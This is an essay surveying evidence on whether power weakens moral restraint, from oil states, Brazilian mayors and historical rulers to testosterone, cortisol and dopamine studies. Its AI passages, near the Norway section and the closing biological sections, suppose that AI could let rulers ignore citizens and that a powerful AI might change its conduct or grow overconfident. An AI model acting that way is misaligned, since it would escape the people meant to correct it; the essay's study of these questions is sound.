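Haber and Menaldo (2011) built *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* around this objection. They collected data going back to 1800 to follow countries before and after they became rich in resources, and found no general tendency for oil or minerals to make countries less democratic. Most of the 53 resource-reliant countries they examined individually had become more democratic over time, and Haber and Menaldo thought resources might have harmed democracy in only eight of the 53.

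Three years later, Ross and the economist Jørgen Juel Andersen reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014). They agreed that there was no strong evidence of a resource curse before the 1970s, but found one from about 1980. They defined the curse narrowly, as a lower chance that an authoritarian country will become democratic. From 1940 to 1980, countries that produced at least $100 of oil per person became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries became democratic at more than twice the rate of the oil producers. When they raised the threshold to $500 per person, the difference was fivefold.

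Their explanation is that foreign companies had previously kept most of the profits. In the 1960s and 1970s, governments in the developing world nationalised their oil industries or forced the companies to accept worse terms, so the money went to rulers instead. Andersen and Ross also point out that although most oil countries became more democratic, countries without oil did so faster, so oil may still have slowed the change.

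Andersen and Ross make the stronger case. If oil protects rulers by freeing them from dependence on taxpayers, it should do so only when the rulers receive the money, and the timing fits. Their result also holds when they compare each country with itself over time, a test that Ross's original finding failed. The evidence is still not conclusive, because six of the eleven countries that were already significant oil producers in 1960 are in the Middle East, and something else that hindered democracy in that region after 1980 could produce much the same pattern.

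### Why Norway is different

Norway was sixteenth on Ross's list of the countries most reliant on oil, with fuel exports worth 13 per cent of its economy in 1995, and it is one of the most democratic countries in the world. This does not contradict Andersen and Ross's argument that oil helps keep dictators in office, because Norway was already a democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969.

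According to selectorate theory, a Norwegian prime minister who kept the oil money for a few friends would lose the next election, because she needs the support of a large share of the voters. The oil gave the government more to spend but did not change whom it had to please. Norway also had a productive economy before the oil, and its government kept collecting high taxes, so it still needed its taxpayers. In the Congo, Mobutu had already eliminated competitive elections and most of his opponents, so copper and foreign aid helped him stay in power without the support of most Congolese. A windfall's effect on a country seems to depend largely on who can remove the ruler when the money arrives.

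Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply the idea of a resource curse to artificial intelligence in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). If AI can do most work more cheaply than people, they argue, firms will no longer need employees and governments will no longer need to tax wages, so neither will have much reason to keep people healthy, educated or content. But where voters already control the government, they could tax the owners of AI and share the proceeds, much as Norwegians share their oil money. That objection is weaker if AI can also replace soldiers and police. Despite their wealth, Leopold and Mobutu still needed soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government with automated forces could ignore an election result without risking a mutiny.

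### Mayors who can't stand again

A Brazilian study gives a more precise idea of how much restraint politicians lose when they stop needing voters. In 2003, Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. Brazilian mayors can serve only two terms in a row, so a second-term mayor can't stand in the next election. In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (2011), the economists Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan used the audit reports to compare first-term and second-term mayors. They found that mayors who could stand again stole 27 per cent less than those who could not.

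Second-term mayors had all won re-election, so they might have stolen more because they were a different kind of politician. Ferraz and Finan tested this by comparing them with first-term mayors who went on to win a second term, and still found a difference. Selection is therefore unlikely to explain the result, and it is more likely that the mayors stole more because they had lost a reason to behave well. But second-term mayors had also held power for longer, which could have changed them.

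Brazilian mayors who could stand for re-election stole about 27% less than mayors in their final term, so the hope of re-election prevented only about a quarter of the theft. Mayors in their final term also left most of the federal money alone, so they had some restraint that did not depend on winning the next election.

Some mayors in their final term no doubt thought that stealing was wrong, but they could still go to prison, and many may have wanted to stand for another office later. Ferraz and Finan found that the possibility of re-election made more difference to corruption in places where the courts were less likely to punish it, which suggests that fear of judges can partly replace fear of voters. Some of the restraint that remained in the final term therefore probably also came from dependence on others. Rulers who gave up power they could have kept are a better test of internalised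 restraint than these mayors are.

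## When have rulers and dominant groups held back?

On 23 December 1783, George Washington gave his commission as commander-in-chief of the American army back to Congress. He had just won the war of independence, and according to Milestone Documents' *George Washington*, he had been the only leader the new states had in common. In his *Resignation Address*, Washington said he resigned "with satisfaction the Appointment I accepted with diffidence", and he then went home for Christmas. The US Department of War points out that victorious generals have often seized power instead.

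Historians can learn most from people whose power rose sharply, because they can compare how those people behaved before and after. It also helps to know what those people gave up by holding back, and who could have punished them if they hadn't.

### Two generals who resigned

Washington's best chance to seize power had come in March 1783, when unpaid officers circulated letters urging the army to defy Congress. He talked them out of it. Historians disagree about how close the officers were to mutiny. By December most of the soldiers had gone home, and thirteen state governments with their own militias would probably have resisted a dictator, so prudence may explain part of his restraint.

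Resigning also brought Washington something he valued, the immense respect that Hillman describes in *Resignation of Military Commission*. Many people compared him to Cincinnatus, a Roman who gave up supreme command and returned to his farm. McDonald reports in *Cincinnatus Reborn* that even George III called him "the greatest character of the age", though the only source is the painter Benjamin West, who repeated it later. Washington knew how the scene would look to later generations. A month after resigning, he asked Congress to return the commission so that his grandchildren might one day think about it, as Kaminski (2025) recounts in *George Washington Surrenders His Commission to Congress, 23 December 1783*.

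Washington had exchanged power for status, and that status helped make him president by a unanimous vote in 1789. According to Constituting America's *December 23, 1783*, he accepted the office reluctantly and rejected any form of kingship. He gave up power again in 1797, though no law yet limited presidents to two terms. But he was 65 and tired of politics, so leaving was no great sacrifice.

Washington showed much less restraint towards the people he enslaved, who could not punish him. While he was president in Philadelphia, he sent enslaved servants out of Pennsylvania every few months so that they would not stay long enough to claim their freedom under state law. He did not arrange to free the people he owned until he wrote his will.

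Giving up power is weak evidence of restraint, because a ruler can resign after doing all the harm he wanted. The Roman general Sulla took Rome by force and became dictator in 82 BC. Earlier dictators had held the office for at most six months, but Sulla's term had no limit. In *Civil Wars* (Perseids online edition), the historian Appian calls Sulla the first man he knew of who gave up supreme power voluntarily.

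By then Sulla had killed or banished 90 senators, 15 former consuls and 2,600 knights, according to Appian's text on the website CHLT. Plutarch, in the 1916 translation of *Plutarch's Lives, Vol. IV*, writes that at the town of Praeneste Sulla first gave each prisoner a trial, then ran out of time and had all 12,000 killed together. Some of his victims had merely owned something desirable. Quintus Aurelius, a quiet man, found his name on a list of the condemned and said that his country estate was prosecuting him. When Ofella, one of Sulla's own officers, insisted on standing for consul, Sulla had a centurion kill him in the Forum and, according to Plutarch, watched from a temple.

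Appian found it astonishing that Sulla then dismissed his bodyguard and walked about Rome with a few friends, offering to explain his actions to anyone who asked. In the Perseids text, only a boy reproaches him. But Sulla still had protection. According to the popular history site Imperium Romanum, he had freed about 10,000 young slaves and given them his family name, which secured him against revolt. His veterans also lived on land he had confiscated for them, which they would have lost if his enemies had returned.

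Historians dispute when Sulla resigned and whether he had always meant to leave once he had rewritten the constitution. Some date the resignation as early as 81 BC. Plutarch wondered whether power had changed Sulla or revealed the character he already had, and left the question open. We can infer from the resignation that he could live without office, but not whether he would spare people who stood in his way.

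### People who changed

Nero was not yet seventeen when he became emperor of Rome in AD 54. The reference site Roman Emperors describes his first five years as good government under the influence of his mother Agrippina, his tutor Seneca and Burrus, the commander of the imperial guard. Seneca wrote his speeches, and Tacitus records in *The Annals* that older Romans noticed Nero was the first emperor to need another man's eloquence. Nero later had his mother and his wife killed. The historian Eutropius, in the text published by Dickinson College Commentaries, also lists Nero's brother among his victims.

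Nero's official powers hardly changed during his reign, but the number of people who could restrain him fell. Agrippina died in 59, Burrus died in 62, and Seneca withdrew from court the same year. This fits the idea that power removes the need to behave well. But Nero was also growing from a boy into a man, which may explain the change instead.

Nero's good beginning may also be partly a legend. Tacitus thought that Nero poisoned his stepbrother Britannicus in 55, during the supposedly good years. The emperor Trajan praised five years of Nero's reign. Later writers took him to mean the first five, but he may have been referring to the buildings of the last five. Griffin, in *Golden Age*, notes that Tacitus and the historian Cassius Dio agree that Seneca and Burrus dominated the early government but disagree about how long this lasted and how the two advisers used their influence.

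Vespasian was the last of four emperors who ruled Rome in the year after Nero's death. Tacitus wrote in his *Histories* that Vespasian, "unlike any of his predecessors, was changed for the better by power" (translation from Early Christian Writings). Galba, the first of the four, had governed Africa with moderation and Spain with integrity, but Tacitus wrote that everyone would have thought him fit to be emperor if he had never become one. Good conduct under superiors was apparently a poor guide to how a man would act once he had none.

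Tacitus's remark about Vespasian is famous but hard to check. Damon (2006), in *Potior utroque Vespasianus*, points out that the surviving part of the *Histories* covers only about the first eight months of Vespasian's ten-year reign, and that he spent those months away from Rome. His side committed atrocities during that time, including the sack of the Italian city of Cremona, but ancient writers blamed the sack on a general or a freedman. Damon concludes that Tacitus presents Vespasian as better than his rivals, "but not necessarily good". Tacitus also acknowledged that his own public career had begun under Vespasian.

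Before 1949, Mao Zedong led a guerrilla army that needed peasants to feed and hide it, and its rules forbade soldiers to take even a needle or a piece of thread from them. After he won the civil war, he needed the peasants far less than they needed him. During the Great Leap Forward, which he launched in 1958, officials seized grain from villages that were already starving. Most estimates of the death toll are between 15 and 45 million. When his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in 1959, Mao dismissed him and continued it.

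But Mao was already brutal before 1949. His purges in the early 1930s killed thousands of fellow communists, and in 1948 his army besieged the city of Changchun until tens of thousands of civilians starved. From the start, the army may have treated peasants well only because it depended on them. In their biography *Mao: The Unknown Story* (2005), Jung Chang and Jon Halliday argue that he was always callous, though many historians have criticised how they used their sources. The Chinese Communist Party officially concluded in 1981 that he grew arrogant as his prestige reached its peak. The party had good reason to prefer that account, because it blamed Mao for the mistakes and protected the revolution's reputation.

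Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery and became a leading American abolitionist, described how power over a slave changed an ordinary person. In his *Narrative* of 1845, he arrives as a child at the Baltimore home of Hugh and Sophia Auld. Sophia had never controlled a slave before. She was kind to everyone in trouble, and she began teaching Douglass to read. Hugh told her to stop, saying that reading would make a slave unmanageable. She obeyed, and eventually became stricter than her husband, snatching newspapers out of the boy's hands. Douglass attributed the change to "the fatal poison of irresponsible power".

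Douglass's account is valuable because he knew Sophia before and after she became cruel, and because the powerful seldom leave such a record of themselves. But it is one man's memory of his childhood, written to persuade readers that slavery damaged owners too. It also contains a second explanation, that power gave Sophia the opportunity to be cruel, but she learned cruelty from her husband, Hugh, and their neighbours. Douglass wrote in 1855 that she had needed some training and hardening before she could treat him as a slave.

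### The Chatham Islands

The Moriori lived on the Chatham Islands, about 900 kilometres east of New Zealand's South Island. For centuries they had kept a law against killing, which they traced to a chief named Nunuku. In November and December 1835, a British ship brought about 900 people from two Māori tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, to the islands. According to the official account in New Zealand's *Moriori Claims Settlement Act 2021*, the newcomers had heard the islands were attractive and expected little resistance.

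The ship was overcrowded, and most of the first passengers arrived ill. According to *The British*, an entry in Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia, the Moriori nursed them back to health. For a short time, the Moriori had a good deal of power over the newcomers, who needed their food and were outnumbered about two to one. But the newcomers had guns, and when they recovered they began walking across the islands to claim the land.

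About 1,000 Moriori men met to decide what to do. The younger ones wanted to fight and thought their numbers gave them a chance. The elders replied that Nunuku's law was a covenant with their gods, and the meeting decided not to fight. The newcomers then killed around 300 people, about a sixth of the population, and enslaved the rest. According to the journalist Tony Verdon, the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates Māori and Moriori claims against the Crown, later found that the captors had for a time killed Moriori at whim and forbidden them to marry. Moriori elders recorded 1,561 deaths between 1835 and 1863, many from diseases Europeans had brought. In 1862 only 101 Moriori remained. Their descendants were proud that no Moriori had killed a Māori, according to Te Ara's *Chatham Islands*.

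Few groups have lost so much by keeping a moral rule. No human authority would have punished the Moriori for defending themselves. Some may have privately doubted that they could beat people with guns, and if so, prudence played a part, but the surviving argument was about the law.

The invaders described their own conduct in 1870, when a court met to decide who owned the islands. *Contextualising the Decisions of the Native Land Court* (Boast, 2010) reproduces the evidence of Rakataau, a Ngāti Mutunga witness. "We caught all the people, not one escaped," he said, and the killing was "in accordance with our custom". If he was right, power did not erode the invaders' restraint, because their morality had never protected defeated strangers.

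Rakataau had a reason to describe the conquest this way, though. The court gave great weight to conquest before 1840, so a more complete and customary invasion gave him a stronger claim to the land. His side won more than 97 per cent of it. Brett (2015), in *'The miserable remnant of this ill-used people'*, argues that the invaders departed from Māori tradition, and that contact with British colonists had given them the means and some of the ideas for what they did. The history is still contested. When Parliament was considering the settlement, the Ngāti Mutunga of the islands questioned the accuracy of the official account, but the committee examining the *Moriori Claims Settlement Bill* kept it as an accurate summary of what Moriori and the Crown had agreed.

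### Britain and the slave trade

Britain was the world's leading slave-trading nation when Parliament banned the trade in 1807. Its ships had carried 52 per cent of the people transported across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and its colonies grew 55 per cent of the world's sugar. Britain then spent sixty years trying to make other countries stop. In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, Kaufmann and Pape (1999) call this the most expensive international moral effort in modern history.

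They estimate that about 5,000 Britons died in the campaign, mainly of disease, and that it cost an average of 1.78 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. For comparison, rich countries' foreign aid without commercial conditions averaged 0.23 per cent of national income between 1975 and 1996.

| Source of loss | Share of national income per year |
|---|---|
| Slave trade, including supplies to traders | 0.55% |
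| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Higher sugar prices | 0.24% |
| Less work for ships carrying sugar | 0.23% |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs | 0.05% |

These figures add up to 1.95 per cent, not 1.78. The difference equals the figure for West African exports, so Kaufmann and Pape may have counted that loss within another item. Most of the total is money that Britain could have made and didn't. That is the right thing to count when measuring restraint, but estimating it requires guessing how British trade would otherwise have grown. The compensation is also partly a transfer within Britain, since many slave owners lived there.

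The naval campaign cost Britain a small share of its national income, but Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports that over 14 per cent of the fleet was on anti-slavery patrol at the campaign's height. The patrols captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people. Even so, slavers shipped an average of 525,000 people per decade between 1811 and 1850. The trade fell sharply only after Brazil, under British coercion, began enforcing a ban in 1850.

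French and American observers suspected that Britain was using its campaign against the slave trade to gain control of the seas. Kaufmann and Pape reply that Britain's naval bases in West Africa were almost useless for anything except that campaign, and that stopping foreign ships damaged relations with France and contributed to a war scare with the United States. They also reject the theory that Britain gave up slavery because its sugar islands were already failing. World sugar production reached a record in 1805, and Britain's share of it fell to 15 per cent by 1850.

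Most Britons had thought slavery wrong since the mid-eighteenth century, but almost nobody tried to stop it before the 1780s. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown discusses this gap between belief and action in Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*. He thinks people usually live by their ideals only selectively.

According to Kaufmann and Pape, action against slavery came from Protestants outside the Church of England, such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists, who saw it as part of a corrupt order that also oppressed them. The same aristocrats and bishops who defended the planters barred these Dissenters from universities and public offices. Many Dissenters also believed that God punished whole nations for their sins, and some took the loss of the American colonies as a warning. They wanted to reform England morally as much as to free Africans, whose cultures they mostly despised.

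The Dissenters never had a majority, but they were lucky in their allies. In 1807, conservatives who feared demands for wider reform saw the slave trade as the easiest thing to concede, because ending it would not change who held power at home. After 1832, when more of the middle class gained the vote, Dissenters made up about 21 per cent of the electorate and often held the balance between the parties. Governments then found it safer to keep pursuing slavers than to stop. Kaufmann and Pape call such a bargain a "saintly logroll", in which ordinary politicians make concessions to win the support of people who will not compromise on a moral cause.

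The case of the Chatham Islands supports this explanation. Britain annexed them in 1842, nine years after Parliament voted to free the slaves in its colonies and while the British navy was hunting slave ships in the Atlantic. Britain knew that the Moriori were enslaved, but did nothing to help them until the late 1850s. The Waitangi Tribunal's *Te Manutukutuku Issue 53* (2001) reports the finding that the Crown could have intervened and that its failure to do so cost many lives. Britain had the same law and professed the same morality in both oceans, but the Moriori had no bloc of British voters behind them.

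Britain's campaign also involved a great deal of force, including searches of Portuguese and Brazilian ships without those countries' consent, which shows that a powerful country can hold back from one wrong and still coerce other countries. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* concludes from the case that liberals should use force sparingly.

### Spain's argument with itself

In 1542, Charles V of Spain issued the New Laws, which banned the enslavement of Indigenous people in the Americas. They also barred new *encomiendas*, grants that entitled a colonist to the labour or tribute of a group of Indigenous people, and required existing ones to end when their holders died.

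The people who gained from these laws had almost no way to reward Charles, but those who lost could do him serious harm. Colonists in Peru rebelled, and in 1546 they killed the viceroy who had come to enforce the laws. Charles had already withdrawn the clause that ended the grants when a holder died. In selectorate theory, a ruler can lose power by behaving well if the supporters he needs profit from abuse, which is close to what happened here.

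In 1550 Emperor Charles V suspended new Spanish conquests while a panel of theologians and lawyers met at Valladolid to hear whether they were just. The scholar Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda argued that Spain could rightly wage war on people who practised human sacrifice and whom he considered naturally inferior. Bartolomé de las Casas, a friar, answered that Spaniards should convert them only by peaceful persuasion. Las Casas had once held an *encomienda*, a grant of Indigenous labour and tribute, but had given it up, along with the income, after deciding that it was a sin. No verdict from the panel survives. Both men claimed to have won, and the conquests resumed.

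Historians disagree about Charles's motives. He consulted his confessors and seems to have worried about his soul, but he also had reason to fear that colonists with hereditary estates an ocean away would become a nobility he could not control. Conscience and self-interest both favoured the New Laws, so we cannot tell from his issuing them which mattered more. His retreat shows that keeping Peru mattered more to him than either his conscience or his fear of a colonial nobility.

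### Four years with the only bomb

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from the summer of 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. It had already dropped two on Japanese cities, but it didn't use or threaten to use more to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Some people wanted it to. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had gone to prison for his pacifism in the First World War, argued in the late 1940s for threatening the Soviets with war unless they accepted international control of atomic weapons. The historian Marc Trachtenberg has shown that senior American officers and officials also took preventive war seriously.

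Restraint was risky, since everyone expected the American nuclear monopoly to end and a hostile country to gain the bomb, but war would have been riskier. In 1947 the United States probably had only a dozen or so bombs, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe in response. NSC-68, a secret policy paper of 1950, rejected preventive war for both moral and practical reasons. It said that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant and that such an attack probably would not force the Soviets to surrender.

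Better evidence of conscience comes from August 1945. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his permission. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible. Japan could not have retaliated, so fear of a counter-attack does not explain the order. But Truman gave up little at the time, because the next bomb would not be ready for about a week and Japan was already offering terms.

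Historians still debate how much moral revulsion mattered in the following years. American leaders never had to choose between an easy victory and their principles, so we cannot infer from their conduct which they would have chosen.

### Belief, politics, identity, cost or fear?

Restraint is better evidence of internalised morality when people give up more to exercise it. By this test, the Moriori are by far the strongest case, followed by Britain. Washington gained more than he lost, and the Americans had practical reasons to avoid another war. Charles V retreated from restraint when it required a greater sacrifice.

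Belief mattered in both cases where restraint required sacrifice, but believing that something was wrong was not enough. Britons disapproved of slavery for decades before they acted. The abolitionists acted because they believed that tolerating it would ruin their own community. The Moriori elders similarly saw their law as part of who they were, and thought their people would lose something essential by breaking it to survive. Washington's wish to be a second Cincinnatus was also about identity, though he needed others to see him that way.

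Whether belief became policy depended on domestic politics. British abolitionists had votes that governments needed, while the friars who pleaded for Indigenous Americans could only appeal to the king. Many of the British campaigners supported restraint out of conviction, but many of the ministers who carried it out did so because they depended on those votes.

Fear of God doesn't fit neatly into either kind of restraint. Nobody on earth could have punished England for trading in slaves, or the Moriori for fighting, but both groups thought a higher power was watching. People who believe this act as though they could be punished however powerful they became, so a gain in earthly power would not end their restraint, though a loss of faith might.

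The cases also differ in whom restraint protected. Washington deferred to Congress but pursued enslaved people who escaped from his household. Rakataau's custom gave the Moriori no protection. In each case, the powerful followed some of their moral rules, but those rules did not cover everyone in their power. A person whose morality leaves a group out can treat that group terribly without any decay of character, and the more power that person has, the more harm they can do.

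### Why history is a biased sample

Counting such cases can't show whether restraint is rare or common. Kaufmann and Pape found "only one clearly qualified case" of costly moral action by a state, so their explanation of it is hard to test. They chose it because it was the most expensive they could find. Countries where religious reformers held the balance of power but no campaign began would be just as informative, but few people write histories of them.

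Abuse usually leaves more records than restraint. Suppose 100 rulers have a chance to seize a neighbour's land, and 20 take it while 80 hold back. If chroniclers record 90 per cent of the seizures but only 5 per cent of the decisions to hold back, historians will know of 18 seizures and 4 acts of restraint. Aggressors will make up about 82 per cent of the rulers in their sample, but only 20 per cent of the original 100.

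The historical record can also understate killings, because killers destroy evidence and their victims may leave no one to write anything down. We know a good deal about the invasion of the Chatham Islands because enough Moriori survived to petition the government, and because a court rewarded the invaders for describing their conquest. Ancient totals for Sulla's death lists range from about 1,640 names to 4,700, according to a note in the Perseids edition of Appian. Tacitus warned at the start of his *Histories* that writers had distorted the truth about emperors to flatter them or out of hatred.

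Rulers who hold back may lose power to rivals who don't, which leaves historians fewer of them to study. A general too scrupulous to march on Rome never became dictator, so historians cannot see how he would have ruled. People who publicly gave up power, like Washington, are remembered partly because they were unusual and partly because they took care to be remembered.

Every ruler on record also depended on other people, and that dependence could cause cruelty as well as prevent it. When Otho seized power in Rome in 69, his soldiers demanded the execution of Marius Celsus, a loyal friend of the murdered Galba. Otho wanted to spare Celsus but did not dare refuse, so he pretended to be furious, had him put in chains and promised him a worse punishment later, which saved his life. Tacitus wrote that Otho did not yet have the authority to prevent a crime, "though he could command it". Damon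 notes that Vitellius, who overthrew Otho three months later, had to use the same trick and kept an officer named Julius Burdo in prison until the troops forgot about him. An emperor who needed no soldiers could have freed both men at once, or killed them without anyone's help.

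## Which effects of power come from the body, and would an AI have them?

Every ruler in history has had a human body, with glands and nerves that may respond to power. If power worsens people's conduct through these bodily responses, an artificial intelligence (AI) could become very powerful without being affected in the same way. But if powerful people behave worse because they no longer need others, lacking a body would not protect an AI from the same change.

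### Testosterone

Men produce much more of the hormone testosterone than women do. Researchers have linked it to efforts to gain and keep high rank, so it might explain why power affects some people more than others. In Bendahan's leadership game, gaining power had a larger effect on leaders with more testosterone.

Mead, Baumeister and colleagues (2018), in *Power Increases the Socially Toxic Component of Narcissism*, looked for the feeling behind such choices. They measured testosterone in the saliva of about 200 people and told all of them that they had come top in tests of leadership. They told some, chosen at random, that they would be the boss in a group task, able to give instructions, evaluate the others and divide the reward. The rest expected to share control and money equally. While waiting for the task, which never took place, everyone answered questions about themselves and how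 people may use power, such as whether a boss can take credit for a subordinate's idea.

Mead and colleagues found that being the boss made people with high testosterone feel more entitled and more willing to misuse power, but did not make them think they were superior. It changed none of these among people with low testosterone. This is some evidence that power can make people feel they deserve more. But the difference in the effect of power between the two groups was significant only for willingness to misuse power (*p* = 0.04), not for entitlement (*p* = 0.09). Being the boss made people feel only slightly more powerful (63 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 55), and nobody had a chance to actually misuse power.

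People with high testosterone may differ from others in many other ways, so researchers have to give people the hormone to find out whether it matters itself. *Testosterone Administration Decreases Generosity in the Ultimatum Game* (Zak, Kurzban and colleagues, 2009) found that 25 men were 27 per cent less generous on testosterone than on a placebo. Other small studies had conflicting results.

*Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences* (Dreber, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial, with 1,000 men in Canada. Half put testosterone gel in their noses, at a dose that raises the level in the blood by 60 to 80 per cent, and the other half used a placebo. The men then played games for money. None of the nine preregistered main tests found an effect. In the dictator game, men who took testosterone gave an average of 4 cents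 less out of $10, with a confidence interval from 30 cents less to 22 cents more. Men with naturally high testosterone were no less generous than others.

Testosterone does not seem to make men less honest either. In *Testing the influence of testosterone administration on men's honesty*, Henderson, Thoelen and colleagues (2018) had 242 people roll a die in private and paid them according to the number they reported. Those who had taken testosterone did not lie significantly more. *Does Testosterone Affect Cognitive Reflection?* (2026) tested 1,000 men and found that testosterone had no significant effect on whether they thought a problem through or trusted their first intuition. Approach-inhibition theory predicts that power makes thinking more automatic. If testosterone were the reason, it should have made the men more intuitive.

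However, these experiments did not vary how much power the men had, so testosterone might still matter when someone's power increases. In *Testosterone promotes dominance behaviors in the Ultimatum Game after players’ status increases*, Inoue, Burriss and colleagues (2023) studied a Japanese university rugby team in which rank depends strictly on seniority. Players said how much money they would offer a teammate and how little they would accept from one, and 30 of them answered again two years later. As the men became more senior, those with more testosterone became more inclined to demand more than they offered. Everyone who stayed in the team rose in rank, so ambition can't explain who rose. But the sample was small, and the researchers measured testosterone without changing it.

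Single-dose trials also can't measure what testosterone does over a lifetime. *Do sex hormones at birth predict later-life economic preferences?* reports that people with more testosterone at birth were later less willing to compete, the opposite of what the researchers expected, and did not differ significantly in other preferences. Given the large trials, a brief rise in testosterone is unlikely to make men selfish. At most, the hormone may strengthen the effect of power in some people.

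### Cortisol and power posing

The adrenal glands release another hormone, cortisol, in response to stress. According to *Leader emergence and affective empathy*, high cortisol usually goes with anxiety and avoiding other people, and low cortisol with a readiness to approach. Power might therefore make people bolder by reducing stress.

In 2010, the psychologists Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported that people could produce this effect just by changing their posture. They had 42 people hold either expansive or hunched positions for two minutes. Those in expansive positions felt more powerful and took more risks, and their testosterone rose while their cortisol fell. Cuddy's talk about "power posing" attracted tens of millions of views, according to Fortune (2016).

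Eva Ranehill and colleagues tried to replicate the experiment in 2015 with 200 people. Those who held expansive poses again said they felt more powerful, but the poses had no significant effect on their hormones or risk-taking. Simmons and Simonsohn (2015) calculated in *Power Posing* that the new results ruled out an increase in risk-taking larger than *d* = 0.06. With 21 people in each group, the original study would have had less than a 6 per cent chance of detecting an effect that small. *Repeatedly adopting power postures does not affect hormonal correlates of dominance* reports that three other teams also failed to reproduce the hormone results.

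Carney disowned the finding in September 2016, in a statement that Decision Science News reproduced. She wrote that the researchers had checked the results several times while still recruiting participants, which makes a false positive more likely. They had also told participants immediately whether they had won a bet. Winning can raise testosterone, and only people who took the bet could win, so winning may have raised the hormone rather than the pose.

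Posture seems to affect how people say they feel. Körner and Schütz, summarising a review of 128 studies for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, report that people in expansive or upright positions felt somewhat more confident and powerful than people who slumped. The effect on behaviour almost disappeared after the researchers corrected for publication bias, and posture had hardly any effect on the body. Cuddy, in *The State of the Science*, defends the effects on feelings and some kinds of behaviour, but accepts that there is too little evidence for any claim about hormones. She says this is partly because different testing methods produce very different hormone readings from the same saliva. The same problem could affect Mead's results.

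Even the reported feelings may partly reflect what participants think researchers want to hear. Lakens (2026), in *Evaluating Dr. Cuddy's Claim*, discusses a study in which German schoolchildren held a pose for a minute. Those who held expansive poses were more likely to report a good relationship with their teacher. The pose could not have changed a relationship developed over months, so Lakens concludes that the children gave the answers they thought the researchers expected. A better mood might also explain their answers. Yet the 2023 review *On power and its corrupting effects* still presents the 2010 hormone results as established.

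The failure of power posing is only weak evidence about whether real power reduces stress, because holding a pose doesn't give a person control over anyone else. *Social correlates of the dominance rank and long-term cortisol levels* reports that high-ranking adult male macaques had lower cortisol than low-ranking ones, though rank made no clear difference among adolescents. Low-ranking adults suffered more severe attacks, and the monkeys attacked most had the highest cortisol. The difference may therefore come from the stress of low rank rather than any effect of high rank.

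### Dopamine in monkeys whose rank changed

Dopamine carries signals between brain cells and helps animals learn about and pursue rewards, so researchers looking for a biological basis for the approach system have often studied it. Cells detect dopamine with receptors, and brain scans can estimate how many receptors of one type, D2, are available. Dominant macaques have more available D2 receptors than subordinate ones.

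*Neural mechanisms of social dominance* describes how Morgan and colleagues tested whether this difference existed before the monkeys had ranks. They compared scans of macaques living alone with scans of macaques living in groups. Receptor levels did not determine which monkeys became dominant, and the difference appeared only after a hierarchy had formed. This is the best evidence that gaining rank changes the brain, because it separates the effect of rank from a selection effect.

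It is less clear that this change makes animals pursue rewards more eagerly. Morgan's dominant monkeys were less attracted to cocaine than subordinate ones. In *Social dominance in rats*, dominant rats took more cocaine than subordinate ones but were no more impulsive. Rank and D2 receptors may also influence each other. *The Roles of Dopamine D2 Receptor in the Social Hierarchy* (Yamaguchi, Lee and colleagues, 2017) found that blocking D2 receptors with a drug made high-ranking macaques and mice less dominant.

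*Is It Possible to Shift from Down to Top Rank?* reports that people with higher social status had more dopamine receptors of this kind available. This is only a correlation, and it concerns status, not power. None of these studies measured moral restraint, so even a clear effect of rank on dopamine would not show that power makes people treat others worse.

An AI has no dopamine, but developers often train AI systems with rewards, which make the rewarded behaviour more likely. A monkey's brain can change when it rises in rank, whereas a language model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) stay the same when someone gives it control of a bank account, unless developers train it further. The model may still behave differently, because it responds to its situation. An AI that kept learning from rewards while it held power could also develop new habits, much as a person can.

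### Hubris syndrome

In 2009, David Owen, a doctor and former British foreign secretary, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson proposed that holding power can cause a personality disorder, which they called hubris syndrome. They listed 14 symptoms, including excessive confidence in one's own judgement and a belief that one answers only to history or God, and required at least three for a diagnosis. They thought the condition usually faded after the person lost power.

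Owen and Davidson used public information about a century of American presidents and British prime ministers to make their diagnoses, and thought that Margaret Thatcher, Tony Blair and George W. Bush had developed the syndrome. They had not examined these three as patients, and they knew how the leaders' decisions had turned out. A confident decision to go to war looks more like a symptom if the war goes badly. Half of the symptoms overlap with narcissistic personality disorder, so some leaders may have had them before they took office.

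Psychiatrists' standard manuals do not list hubris syndrome, and Owen and Davidson identified no brain or hormonal change that causes it. If it exists, years of flattery could cause it. An AI could also become overconfident if it learned from people who always praised its decisions.

### Did people evolve to exploit power?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, argued in 2008 that people abuse power because their ancestors had more children by doing so. If a chief could take several wives and give his own children more of the meat, men who did this would have left more descendants than equally powerful men who didn't. But a man who announced that he wanted to be chief for these reasons would have found few supporters, and a man who lied about his reasons might have been found out.

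Yudkowsky thought evolution could have solved this problem by making ambitious people sincere. A young rebel believes that the chief is corrupt and that the tribe would be better off if he took over. Once he has power, he enjoys it and finds reasons to keep it. It seems fair to him that he should have more wives and his children more food. He didn't plan any of this, but he inherited feelings that helped his ancestors reproduce, and some of them appear only when he gains power.

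If this is right, asking candidates for office about their intentions would be of little use, because they would not know how power would change them. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Yudkowsky therefore recommended that people follow a rule against cheating to gain power even when they are convinced that everyone would benefit, because evolution may have produced that conviction.

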